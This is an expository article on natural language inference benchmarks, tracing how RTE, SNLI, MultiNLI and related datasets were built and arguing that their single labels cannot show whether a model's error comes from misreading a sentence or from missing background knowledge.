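# Why natural language inference benchmarks are poor at diagnosing model failure

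## What natural language inference tests ask and how they are built

Natural language inference (NLI), also called recognizing textual entailment (RTE), is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise, which it must take as given, and a hypothesis. It labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built large collections of these pairs and have treated the share a system labels correctly as a measure of how well it understands language.

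The instructions for one of the best-known collections, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), contain a compact example. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and one sample hypothesis for each label:

- "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors.
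- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but the premise leaves both open.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

The contradiction holds only if "the pets" are the same two dogs. Bowman and colleagues discuss a clearer case, in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if there were two boats. Careful reading can't settle which is meant, so whoever builds the dataset has to adopt a convention. In SNLI, both sentences describe the same photographed scene, which removes most of the doubt.

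### Strict entailment and very probable inference

Logicians and linguists usually define entailment strictly: the hypothesis must be true in every situation in which the premise is true. NLI datasets have mostly used a looser rule from the first RTE challenge, a contest that the European research network PASCAL ran in 2005. Its organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, set out the rule in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). A text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given an ordinary grasp of language and common background knowledge. Annotators were to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)".

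One of the organisers' examples shows the difference. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Strictly, this does not follow, since he might have died of his wounds in 1994. The annotators still marked it True. Linguists soon disputed whether inferences like this belong in such a test.

The 2005 data had only two labels, True and False, so contradictions and neutral pairs were both labelled False. It was small, with 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing. Annotators collected the pairs from seven kinds of application. For question answering, they took a question such as "Who is Ariel Sharon?", turned it into a statement containing a candidate answer, and paired the statement with a passage from a search. A second judge then labelled each pair. The organisers discarded the roughly 20%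 on which the two judges disagreed, and one of them removed about another 13% as controversial, so about a third of the original examples were left out. This made the labels cleaner, but the sample no longer represented the inferences people meet in ordinary text. The organisers warned that scores would not predict performance in any particular application.

### Elicited, judged and recast datasets

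Later datasets differ mainly in who writes the hypothesis and where the label comes from. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) sorts them into elicited, judged and recast datasets.

In an elicited dataset, a worker receives a premise and a label, then writes a hypothesis to fit the label. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote SNLI this way from photo captions. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, used the same method for its successor, MultiNLI. They wanted more varied language than captions, which describe visible scenes and seldom involve time, belief or possibility, so they drew premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and the 9/11 Commission's report. They also kept five of the genres out of the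 training data so that models could be tested on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Elicitation is cheap and quick, which is how these two corpora grew to hundreds of thousands of pairs. It also lets the workers decide which inference each pair tests, and their habits when asked for, say, a false sentence can leave annotation artifacts, patterns that give away the label. To check the labels, four more workers judged about a tenth of SNLI and all of MultiNLI's development and test pairs. The majority among the five votes became the "gold" label that counts as correct. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs in either corpus. One SNLI premise describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and its hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the test treats neutral as right and the other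 two answers as equally wrong.

In a judged dataset, people only label pairs that already exist. SciTail turns school science questions and their answers into statements and automatically pairs these with sentences from science texts for crowdworkers to judge. In JOCI, another judged dataset, workers rated each hypothesis on a five-point scale from impossible to very likely. To get the usual three labels, Poliak and colleagues mapped the top rating to entailment, the bottom one to contradiction and everything between to neutral. This mapping treats a very likely hypothesis as one that follows, much as the 2005 challenge did.

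Researchers build a recast dataset by converting annotations made for another purpose into inference pairs, mostly with programs. *Inference is Everything* (White, Rastogi and colleagues, 2017) proposed this as a general strategy, and *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation* (Poliak, Haldar and colleagues, 2018) applied it to 13 existing datasets. Some of those datasets record whether an event in a sentence happened. The pondering in "I'll need to ponder" is marked as not having happened, so the template "The Event happened" yields the hypothesis "The pondering happened" with the label "not entailed". Recast data is more informative about errors than elicited data because every pair comes from an annotation of a known feature of meaning. However, recasting makes the sentences less natural. For example, one earlier recast set, built by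 swapping single words, contains the hypothesis "That is the road the system works".

| Dataset | Method | Pairs | Labels | Source of premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First PASCAL RTE | pairs that annotators chose or wrote | 1,367 | 2 | mainly news text |
| SNLI | elicited | 570,152 | 3 | captions of Flickr photographs |
| MultiNLI | elicited | about 433,000 | 3 | ten genres of speech and writing |
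| SICK | judged | about 10,000 | 3 | existing sentences after rule-based edits |
| SciTail | judged | about 25,000 | 2 | science texts |
| JOCI | judged | about 30,000 | 3, from a five-point scale | earlier datasets, including SNLI |
| Diverse NLI Collection | recast | 570,459 | 2 | 13 datasets covering seven phenomena |

### The case for NLI as a general test

NLI was attractive partly because it commits nobody to a theory of meaning. The organisers of the 2005 PASCAL challenge called their definition operational, meaning that it was the criterion they gave their annotators, and they left its relation to formal logic aside. Any program that could output a label could compete. Sixteen groups submitted systems, some of which counted shared words while others ran logical provers, and all were scored on the same scale. Most scores were between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and the organisers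 reported that some of the best came from rather naive word-based methods.

Another argument for NLI was that it covers many aspects of language. Whether a hypothesis follows can depend on negation, quantity, time, word meaning or what a pronoun refers to, so a system that always labels correctly must handle them all. Poliak and colleagues collect several strong statements of this view, including Yoav Goldberg's 2017 remark that solving NLI perfectly would take human-level understanding of language.

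Williams and colleagues made the most specific case for using NLI to test understanding. Translation and dialogue also depend on understanding, they argued, but a system for either must solve other hard problems too, such as producing structured output, and could perform poorly because of those. They argued that NLI avoids those problems and only requires a system to extract good representations of what sentences mean from the meanings of words and the way they combine. If that were right, a wrong label would be fairly direct evidence that the system had failed to capture a sentence's meaning.

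Their own dataset does not fit the claim well. They told workers to write hypotheses using the premise "and what you know about the world", and they note that hypotheses can rely heavily on such knowledge. A model could therefore represent both sentences perfectly and still get the label wrong because it lacks a fact about the world.

### Ranking systems and finding out why one fails

If one system labels 90% of a large enough test set correctly and another labels 88%, that is a sound reason to prefer the first for similar data. But the scores don't show what went wrong in the remaining cases. The second system might fail on nearly every negated sentence and do very well otherwise, or its errors might have nothing in common.

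*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) traces both purposes through the field's history. The PASCAL challenges were mainly for comparing systems on material from real applications. FraCaS, a hand-built suite from the 1990s, tested which kinds of inference a system could perform. Most researchers used the later SNLI and MultiNLI datasets to compete for the top score. Poliak quotes an objection from White and colleagues that this contest "does not lead to an understanding of which linguistic properties" the winning system captures better.

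The standard benchmarks have ranked models reasonably well. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models of several sizes on five NLI benchmarks and found that nearly all of the benchmarks separated the larger models from the smaller ones. They then read 40 of the MultiNLI answers marked wrong for the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B. All 40 pairs left some room for interpretation, and for one of them, 31 of 100 human annotators had given the model's answer. A benchmark can evidently rank models sensibly even when many of the errors it records for the best model are not clearly errors.

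To find out why a system fails, it helps to have more than a label to look at. A meaning representation is a formal structure, such as a logical formula, that states what a sentence means. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", the sentence "No capital city flooded" becomes:

¬∃x (capital(x) ∧ flooded(x))

The sign ¬ means "it is not the case that", ∃x means "there is an x such that", and ∧ means "and". The predicate capital(x) means "x is a capital city", and flooded(x) means "x flooded". The whole formula therefore means that no capital city flooded.

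If this sentence is the premise and "Paris did not flood", or ¬flooded(paris), is the hypothesis, the hypothesis follows only with the help of a fact that the premise does not state, capital(paris). A system that lacks this fact will answer "neutral". A system that has this fact but misreads the premise as "Some capital city did not flood", ∃x (capital(x) ∧ ¬flooded(x)), will also answer "neutral", because the misread premise does not settle whether Paris flooded. The first error comes from a gap in background knowledge and the second from a failure of semantic interpretation, the work of getting from a sentence's words and structure to its meaning. Both errors produce the same label, but the formulas for the premise differ, so semantic parsing, the task of translating sentences into such formulas, appeals to critics of NLI as an alternative test.

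### Scores and uses in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the two big elicited sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, have been high for years. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, by Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), lists MultiNLI accuracies of 91.1% for DeBERTa and 92.2% for T5, models from around 2020 that their developers fine-tuned (trained further) on the task. General-purpose chat models do not necessarily do better. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports 93.1% on SNLI and 90.6% on MultiNLI for a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, against 87.9% and 82.6% for GPT-4o-mini, which had no training examples from either set. Fine-tuning probably teaches a model a dataset's labelling conventions along with anything it teaches about language, and the accuracy figure does not separate the two. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models generally reach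 human level on held-out items from the corpus they were trained on, but remain well short of it on inference across varied fields of knowledge.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is harder because its builders rewarded workers for writing pairs that a strong model got wrong. In 2024 Madaan and colleagues found no model above 70% on its hardest portion. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports that a commercially hosted model averaged 77.9% over all three portions, higher than its score on MultiNLI. Researchers still treat SNLI and ANLI as the easy and hard ends of a range. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses them this way and reports that replacing the text with simple graphs lowers a model's accuracy by 1.9 points on SNLI and 14 on ANLI.

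None of these figures describes the strongest systems of late 2026. Dikaios and colleagues note that developers of large language models now report broader reasoning tests, and that NLI scores have become scarce. Meanwhile, NLI models are now used to check other models' output automatically. Poliak describes attempts from 2019 and 2020 to catch errors in machine-written summaries with entailment models, the earlier of which were not accurate enough. *HalluScan* (2026) tests a version in which a language model splits a response into separate claims, and the program finds the most relevant passage of the source for each. A DeBERTa model trained on MultiNLI then estimates the probability that the passage (the premise) entails the claim (the hypothesis). The response's hallucination score is one minus the average of these probabilities. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination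 Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) also check each claim with a small entailment model, but they flag the whole response if even one claim is confidently contradicted.

A checker that compares claims with a source should reject a claim the source does not support, even if the claim is true. The workers who wrote MultiNLI were allowed to use what they knew about the world, so a model trained on their labels may well accept a true but unsupported claim.

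## Why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause

Most people who accept the premise "There are Algerians in Paris" will also accept the hypothesis "There are Algerians in France". Strictly, the premise does not entail the hypothesis, because nothing in the premise places Paris in France. Korman, Mack and colleagues discuss this pair in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018), a philosophical study of what NLI datasets are supposed to capture, and point out that someone who thinks Paris is in Italy could believe the premise without believing the hypothesis.

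An NLI answer usually depends in this way on the premise P together with some unstated knowledge K. So the question for a system is whether P and K jointly entail the hypothesis H:

P, K ⊨ H

The sign ⊨ means that H is true in every situation where everything to its left is true. In the example, K is the single fact that Paris is in France.

K needs some limit, since a system that could draw on every fact could derive any true hypothesis from any premise. *Textual Entailment Search Pilot* (2009), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guidelines for a later RTE contest, adds the condition that K alone must not entail H. In one example, the hypothesis is "The ice is melting in the Antarctic" and the premise is a speaker's remark that this time the problem is man-made. A reader knows from the surrounding article that "the problem" is the melting ice. That knowledge entails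 the hypothesis without the remark, so the annotators judged that the remark did not entail it.

### Several routes to one wrong label

Another pair in the NIST guidelines has the premise "Its second flight was absolutely successful" and the hypothesis "The Airbus A380 flew its maiden test flight". The article makes clear that "its" refers to the A380, and the annotators answered yes, because a plane that has made a second flight has also made a first. A system could answer no for quite different reasons:

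- It takes "its" to refer to some other aircraft, and so misreads the premise. The same data contains a trap of this kind, where "this plane" turns out to be a Boeing 747.
- It has no rule that a second flight requires a first.
- It has the right reading and the right rule but fails to put them together.
- It takes a stricter view of which knowledge it may use. The premise does not state that the first flight was a test flight, and a cautious system might decline to assume so.

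In the last case, the system may not have made a mistake. The NIST annotators had to rule on many such questions. They did not accept that Orhan Pamuk "went to court on 16 December 2005" from a sentence that gave this as the expected date, even though other articles in the collection confirmed that the trial opened that day. A system that used those articles would be marked wrong for a true answer.

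The answer key can also rest on debatable facts. The annotators accepted that a receding glacier in Alaska's Kenai Fjords shows that the ice is melting in the Arctic, reasoning that Alaska is in the Arctic. The glacier is about 700 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle. A system that defined the Arctic as the area north of the Circle would answer no, and its developers would see only another error.

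### Two invented models with the same score

A small calculation shows how much a score can hide. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose a model interprets both sentences of a pair correctly with probability i and has the necessary knowledge with probability k, and suppose these are independent. When it has both, it answers correctly. Otherwise it guesses among the three labels and is right a third of the time. Its expected accuracy is

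accuracy = ik + (1 − ik)/3

Model A reads well but knows too little, and Model B is the reverse:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct interpretation (i) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of having the knowledge (k) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy on the original pairs | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the knowledge supplied (k = 1) | 93.3% | 73.3% |

The two models need different repairs, but a developer cannot tell from the ordinary score which model needs which. Solving the formula for ik gives (3 × accuracy − 1)/2, which is 0.54 for both models. Any i and k whose product is 0.54 would give the same score, including those of a model that reads perfectly but lacks nearly half the facts. A longer test would measure the product more precisely but would not determine i and k separately. If the test supplies the missing facts, accuracy depends only on i, so a developer can calculate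 i and then divide 0.54 by it to get k.

In real tests, interpretation and knowledge may well be linked, for instance if both tend to fail on unfamiliar subjects. If we don't assume they are independent, the share of pairs on which a model has both could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6, for A and B alike. Accuracy could then be anywhere from 66.7% to 73.3%, and we still could not use it to tell the models apart.

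The calculation also assumes that every pair needs both abilities, that the answer key is right and that the model reasons perfectly from whatever it has. If the model reasons correctly only with probability r, the score depends on the product of i, k and r. Even after the knowledge is supplied, the score still depends on the product of i and r. Supplying a fact also isn't quite the same as setting k to 1, because the model has to interpret the sentence that states the fact.

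A case much like the invented one occurred in the 2009 RTE challenge. Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask not what Textual Entailment can do for You*, compared the anonymised answers of the competing systems. Systems G and H scored 66.2% and 67.0% on the same 600 pairs but agreed on only 69% of them. Each was right on more than 90 pairs that the other got wrong. The two systems must have had different strengths, but those strengths can't be identified from the scores.

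Sammons and colleagues also describe what they call the interaction problem. In their example, the premise mentions "the purchase of LexCorp by BMI", and the hypothesis is "BMI acquired another company". To infer the hypothesis, a reader must match "another company" with LexCorp, treat the noun "purchase" as an action, see that BMI is the buyer and know that buying is a way of acquiring. A system that fails at any of these steps is likely to get the pair wrong, so solving just one of them perfectly may barely raise the score.

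Suppose, again with invented figures, that each pair needs five abilities and a system has each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. It has all five on 33% of the pairs and guesses between two labels on the rest, so it scores 66.4%. If its developers make one of the five abilities perfect, completely solving that subproblem, the score rises by only about four points, to 70.5%.

This makes it hard to find the cause of a failure by removing parts of a system. In the 2009 challenge, participants removed knowledge resources such as WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings, to see how much each contributed to their systems. Most removals made little or no difference. Sammons and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that the resources were of little use, because other failures on the same pairs could have hidden their effect.

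### Which knowledge a system may use

Linguists raised the problem in the first year of the RTE challenges. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) welcomed the PASCAL contest as a test of language understanding "separate from the ability to cope with world knowledge", although its organisers had told annotators to assume common background knowledge. Zaenen and colleagues found that many of the development pairs did not fit any kind of inference they could define.

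One proposed classification is based on what an author commits to by writing a sentence. An entailment follows from what the author asserts, given what the words mean. "Bill murdered John" entails "Bill killed John". Negation reverses the direction, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John", but not the other way round. Systems that only check whether the premise contains the material in the hypothesis will get sentences like these wrong.

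A conventional implicature, which many linguists call a presupposition, is something the author takes for granted by choosing a particular wording. An author who writes either "Kerry realized that Bush was right" or "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" is committed to Bush's being right. Similarly, "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not.

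Conversational implicatures are weaker and rest on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as they know. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, but the author can add that all of them may be dead without contradicting the first statement. Zaenen and colleagues would still count the inference as valid in a test that shows one sentence without context. Under strict entailment, the same pair is neutral, so a system that answers "neutral" may have missed the implicature or may have correctly applied the strict rule.

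The remaining source is world knowledge, which Zaenen and colleagues admitted they could not define as clearly as the others. They wanted to include calendars, basic geometry and stable, widely known facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq. For anything beyond these, they asked the organisers to state explicitly what they allowed.

Two PASCAL pairs show why a wrong answer does not reveal its cause. In one, the premise reports the death of a farmer who had been in contact with cows suffering from BSE, "the so-called mad cow disease". The hypothesis gives "bovine spongiform encephalopathy" as another name for mad cow disease, and the answer key marks it True. The premise never expands the abbreviation. Zaenen and colleagues note that BSE can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, so a reader has to know which of the possible expansions is a disease.

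In the other pair, the premise quotes the Nirvana singer Kurt Cobain and mentions his "Teen Spirit" coda. The hypothesis is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, and the answer key labels it False. This inference also needs one outside fact, that people often shorten the song's title to "Teen Spirit". The annotators apparently allowed readers to expand a disease's short name but not a song's.

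Whether either pair meets NIST's later condition, that K alone must not entail H, depends on which facts the annotators put into K, and the dataset doesn't record them. The condition excludes the song pair if K contains the fact that Nirvana recorded the song. It also excludes the disease pair if K contains the fact that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is mad cow disease. If K contains only what each short name stands for, the premise contributes something in both pairs, and both could meet the condition. A system that gave both pairs the same answer would lose a point on one of them, whatever it knew.

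Zaenen and colleagues considered some other labels to be plain mistakes. In one pair labelled True, the premise is that green cards are "becoming more difficult to obtain" and the hypothesis is that they are difficult to obtain now. Something can become harder and still be easy, so a system that interpreted "becoming" correctly would be marked wrong. In another pair labelled True, the premise is that female employees are suing Wal-Mart over being kept out of management jobs, and the hypothesis is that the suit is for "sexual discrimination". Zaenen and colleagues thought this inference required specialised legal knowledge.

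As a remedy, they proposed adding constructed pairs that target the kinds of inference they had described. They expected the objection that made-up sentences are artificial, and answered that separating linguistic from world knowledge is artificial anyway, and that researchers will never solve the problem "without slicing the task into manageable pieces".

### Black-box tests and supplied situations

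In *Let's not argue about semantics* (2008), Bos placed the complaint within a broader account of how to evaluate programs that work out what text means. In a glass-box evaluation, the tester compares the meaning representation a system produces with a reference. In a black-box evaluation, the tester looks only at how the system responds to inputs. NLI is a black-box test, and Bos liked its neutrality between theories of meaning and its use of text about any subject. He also doubted that researchers would easily agree on what a reference representation should contain.

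Bos repeated the point from Zaenen and colleagues that PASCAL pairs make it difficult to separate semantics from acquiring background knowledge. He added that the organisers had not designed the pairs to measure particular phenomena, which makes it hard to find out why a system fails or succeeds.

He contrasted this with the hand-built FraCaS suite, which was designed to limit the knowledge each item needs. One item asks whether every European can travel freely within Europe. Its premises are that every European has the right to live in Europe, that every person with this right can travel freely there, and that every European is a person. The last premise is too obvious for ordinary text to state, but it was included so that the answer would not depend on what the system already knows, which amounts to setting k to 1.

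Bos also proposed a black-box test called textual model checking. The tester gives the system a sentence and a complete description of a small situation, and the system decides whether the sentence is true in that situation. "Model" is used here in its logical sense, meaning a list of the things that exist and their properties and relations.

Bos's example describes Bill, Hillary, Harvard, Stanford and two graduation events. Bill graduates in one event and Hillary in the other, and both events are linked to Harvard. Anything the description leaves out counts as false. To check "Hillary graduated from Stanford", a system looks for a graduation involving Hillary. The only one it finds is linked to Harvard and not to Stanford, so the sentence is false. "Bill or Hillary graduated" is true, but Bos marks "Either Bill or Hillary graduated" as false because both did.

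Facts learned elsewhere do not help a system here and may mislead it. If Bill and Hillary are the Clintons, neither of whom studied at Harvard, then "Hillary did not graduate from Harvard" is true in the real world but false according to the description. A system that gets it wrong may be relying on facts about the Clintons instead of the description.

Model checking rules out missing knowledge as a cause of a wrong answer, but it still yields only true or false. When the answer is wrong, the system may have misinterpreted the sentence, or it may have interpreted it correctly but checked it incorrectly against the description. Bos acknowledged that the test is also not completely neutral between theories, because the system and the description must use the same names for properties and relations. He could not say how hard it would be to build a large collection of natural examples.

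Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) apply the argument to neural networks in *SyGNS*, citing Bos. They write that "it is often difficult to figure out why the NLI model fails", partly because the task combines interpreting the target phenomenon with acquiring background knowledge. The difficulty had grown since 2008. The systems Bos had in mind produced a logical formula on the way to an answer, which a developer could read, but a neural network that has learned only to output labels produces no formula. Yanaka and colleagues therefore trained networks to translate sentences into formulas, which makes the glass-box evaluation a separate task.

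### The case for testing what ordinary readers infer

Other researchers wanted background knowledge in the test. In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk at Stanford, Manning (2006) described the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common-sense knowledge that takes. He wanted inference that could support a search engine based on meaning, because language technology still could not match meanings in arbitrary text much more accurately than keyword search does.

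The ordinary reader's judgment is the right standard for testing inference in search, because ordinary readers do the searching. A search engine that did not connect Paris with France unless a document stated the connection would be of little use, even if it handled negation well. The user would not be helped by learning that the engine failed because it lacked geographical knowledge rather than grammar. A test that excluded inferences based on such background knowledge would leave out much of what makes the problem hard in practice.

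The strict definition also has problems unrelated to missing knowledge. As Korman and colleagues point out, a self-contradictory premise strictly entails every hypothesis, and every premise strictly entails that El Paso either is or is not the capital of Texas. No annotator would accept such pairs as entailments. Under their own definition, a premise textually entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically be justified in inferring what the hypothesis expresses from what the premise expresses. An inference can then rely on facts that people typically know, such as the location of Paris, even if the text doesn't state them.

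Bos wanted cleaner tests but acknowledged that attempts to take background knowledge out of the task usually lead to artificial examples, because natural language is "inherently intertwined with knowledge of the world". For example, FraCaS spells out as a premise that every European is a person. A system could do well on such sentences and still do badly on newspaper text. The RTE organisers moved towards natural text after they and participants called for more realistic data. By 2009, NIST's task required systems to search ten news articles on a topic for every sentence that entails a given hypothesis.

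Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered Manning in 2006 with a short reply entitled *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. They had already drawn that distinction in their 2005 paper, where they called it pointless to keep facts like the location of Baghdad out of the test and asked only for a clearer definition of what was in it. According to Poliak, both Manning and the three linguists objected to calling the task "entailment", because the datasets had moved so far from what linguists mean by the word.

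Manning's own example would have given the linguists little difficulty. In its premise, Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A system should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that there are farming subsidies in the US, but not that Bush abolished subsidies in Europe. If Prodi met Bush, then Bush met Prodi. Talk of abolishing something normally presupposes that it exists, but discussing an action does not imply carrying it out. These judgments all follow from the meanings of words, so the example supports testing ordinary inferences but does not show that they need much knowledge of the world.

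Manning's argument is a good reason to keep pairs that depend on knowledge, but it does not help explain why a system got one of them wrong. A dataset could include such pairs and still help diagnose errors if its builders recorded the facts needed for each inference alongside the pair.

A harder objection is that some failures may not be clearly either misreadings or gaps in knowledge. Choosing the right expansion of "BSE" is part of reading the sentence, but it also takes knowledge of diseases. NIST's guidelines list world knowledge as necessary both for interpreting a sentence and for drawing further inferences from it. Zaenen and colleagues were themselves unsure whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday counts as knowledge of language or of the world. Such cases limit how finely anyone can diagnose errors, but in many others, such as the Algerians in Paris, the missing fact is easy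 to separate from the sentences.

### Insufficient evidence and what would add to it

It may still be possible to find the causes of NLI errors. Yanaka and colleagues qualified their claim with "often difficult" and "partly because". Sammons and colleagues called the single label on each pair "insufficient" for evaluating systems, but they wanted to keep the task. They proposed that annotators mark which phenomena each pair involves, and they tried this on 210 pairs. Systems would still return only a label, but researchers could then see which phenomena a system's errors cluster around.

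Even an unannotated benchmark provides more information than its accuracy figure, because it also shows which wrong label a model chose. Suppose that a model guesses at random when it misreads a sentence, and always answers "neutral" when it reads correctly but lacks the necessary fact. On pairs whose correct label is "entailment", the invented Model A would then answer "contradiction" 3.3% of the time and Model B 13.3%, so their errors would distinguish them. But this requires knowing beforehand how each kind of failure affects a model's answers, which nobody knows for a real system.

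Another option is to write pairs that each test one ability, which *Targeted Textual Entailments* (2007) proposed early on. From "They had a board meeting today", a system should infer that there was a committee meeting and not a plank meeting, which tests whether it has picked the right sense of "board". But a pair written to test one ability can still require world knowledge. To test parsing, the paper uses "I saw the bird using a telescope", from which a system should infer that the speaker used a telescope and the bird did not. The grammar allows both readings, and the fact that birds don't use telescopes rules one out, so a system could fail this parsing test because it doesn't know that fact.

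Follow-up questions about a single pair go further. Suppose a system answers "neutral" for the Algerians in Paris where the key has "entailment". A researcher can add "Paris is in France" to the premise and ask again, and can also ask directly whether Paris is in France. An idealised system that fails for one reason only would respond as follows:

| Reason for the wrong answer | Original pair | Pair with the fact added | Direct question about the fact |
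|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks the fact | wrong | right | wrong |
| Has the fact but uses only what the premise states | wrong | right | right |
| Misreads "There are Algerians in Paris" | wrong | wrong | right |
| Fails to combine the premise with the fact | wrong | wrong | right |

Adding the fact corrects the answer both for a system that lacked it and for one that was applying the strict rule, so the direct question is needed to distinguish them. Real systems don't always fit one of these two cases, and the added sentence may also hint at the answer the researcher expects. Still, three answers narrow the possibilities much more than one does. Researchers can easily ask a present-day chat model such questions, whereas the systems of 2005 could only return labels.

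Natural language inference questions allow only three answers, so a wrong answer does not show whether the system misread the premise or reasoned badly from it. To tell which, a researcher needs to see how the system interpreted the premise, which a meaning representation would show.

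## Studies that label what knowledge test items require

The builders of the RTE tests recorded only labels, but from 2007 onwards several researchers went through the items and worked out what each inference requires. *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3* (Clark, Murray and colleagues, 2007) does this for a sample from the third challenge and concludes that a system needs substantial knowledge of words and of the world to score well. The amount is hard to quantify, partly because each group of annotators counted something different.

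### One item with its hidden premises written out

LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, wrote a step-by-step proof for each of 108 pairs from RTE-5, the 2009 challenge. The premise of item 56 comes from a CNN report about Nadya Suleman, a Californian who had given birth to octuplets in January. According to the report, four of the octuplets are now at home with Suleman's six other children. The hypothesis is that Suleman has 14 children, and the correct label is "entailment". With the missing premises added, the inference runs:

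1. Suleman gave birth to octuplets (stated).
2. Octuplets are eight children (background knowledge, a definition).
3. Suleman has six other children (stated).
4. 8 + 6 = 14 (background knowledge, arithmetic).
5. Therefore, Suleman has 14 children.

LoBue and Yates call this proof condensed, and a stricter reader could ask for more steps. Steps 1 and 2 yield eight children now only if all the babies survived. If "14 children" means exactly 14, Suleman must also have no children besides the octuplets and those six. The phrase "her six other children" only suggests this, since an author could still add that a seventh lives abroad. Most annotators would leave both assumptions out, so the number of facts an item seems to need depends partly on when the annotator stops listing them.

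A system can also get this item right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the two added facts. A system that counts only the children at home gets ten and may answer "contradiction", even if it can define octuplets and add. A current language model may have memorized from news coverage that Suleman has 14 children, and ignore the premise. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that other proofs are possible and might need other knowledge, but they expected these differences to matter less over many proofs. That is reasonable for their purpose, finding out which kinds of knowledge are worth collecting, but it doesn't help a developer find out why a system failed on item 56.

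### Four ways of counting

LoBue and Yates selected their 108 pairs from the 600 in RTE-5. They first dropped every pair labelled "unknown", that challenge's word for neutral. They then dropped the pairs that a reader could settle mostly from grammar, from word relations such as synonymy, or by working out what a pronoun refers to. The remaining 108 pairs are 18% of the 600, but this understates the share because the "unknown" pairs were excluded from the start. According to *Decomposing Semantic Inferences* (Cabrio and Magnini, 2013), about 65% of RTE pairs are entailments or contradictions. That would be 390 pairs here, and 108 is about 28% of them. Even 28% is probably low. LoBue and Yates treated abbreviations as linguistic knowledge, for example, so they would not have counted the 2005 pair that depends on knowing what "BSE" stands for.

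The 108 proofs contain 221 statements of world knowledge, about two for each pair. LoBue and Yates sorted them into 20 categories. Some categories describe the content of the knowledge, such as geography, which was the most common at 16.5%, while others describe its logical form. "Functionality", for instance, covers relations that allow only one value, as a person has only one father. Five undergraduates then sorted the same statements independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.678, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

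Agreement varied widely by category. The students agreed almost perfectly about arithmetic (0.968) and geography (0.927) but barely agreed about "prominent relationship" (0.145), which covers, for example, the knowledge that a painter linked with a painting probably painted it. Some statements fit two categories. "Canberra is part of Australia" could be geography or a part-whole relation, and LoBue and Yates decided in advance that geography would take precedence, which they admit biases the frequencies. More seriously, the students only sorted statements that one of the two researchers had already written, so the kappa doesn't measure whether a second person would have written the same statements for the same pair.

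Cabrio and Magnini avoided this problem by having two annotators decide independently which inference steps each pair involves. They labelled 243 RTE-5 pairs, including the 210 that Sammons and colleagues had annotated earlier. Their categories range from synonymy and the passive voice to "general inferences" from common background knowledge. Of the 486 steps the annotators found, 107 (22%) were general inferences, the most frequent category. This figure probably understates the role of world knowledge, which Cabrio and Magnini considered so pervasive that they did not give it a separate category. Their scheme counts facts about geography, for instance, as lexical.

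Cabrio and Magnini compared the two annotators' choices on 90 of the pairs. The annotators chose exactly the same set of phenomena for 58 pairs, but 19 of those were "unknown" pairs in which both found nothing to label. The Dice coefficient, which also counts partial overlap, was 0.78. It is twice the number of labels the annotators shared, divided by the total number of labels from both annotators.

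Garoufi's (2007) thesis on the second RTE challenge, *Towards a Better Understanding of Applied Textual Entailment*, gives a much higher figure. Garoufi annotated all 400 entailment pairs in the challenge's test set and a quarter of the other pairs. Cabrio and Magnini report that 65.75% of the annotated pairs involved "reasoning". But this category is much wider than background knowledge. It includes knowing the order of the days of the week, as well as interpreting "if", filling in words that a sentence omits and drawing conversational implicatures. A system could fail on many of these pairs through poor semantic interpretation alone.

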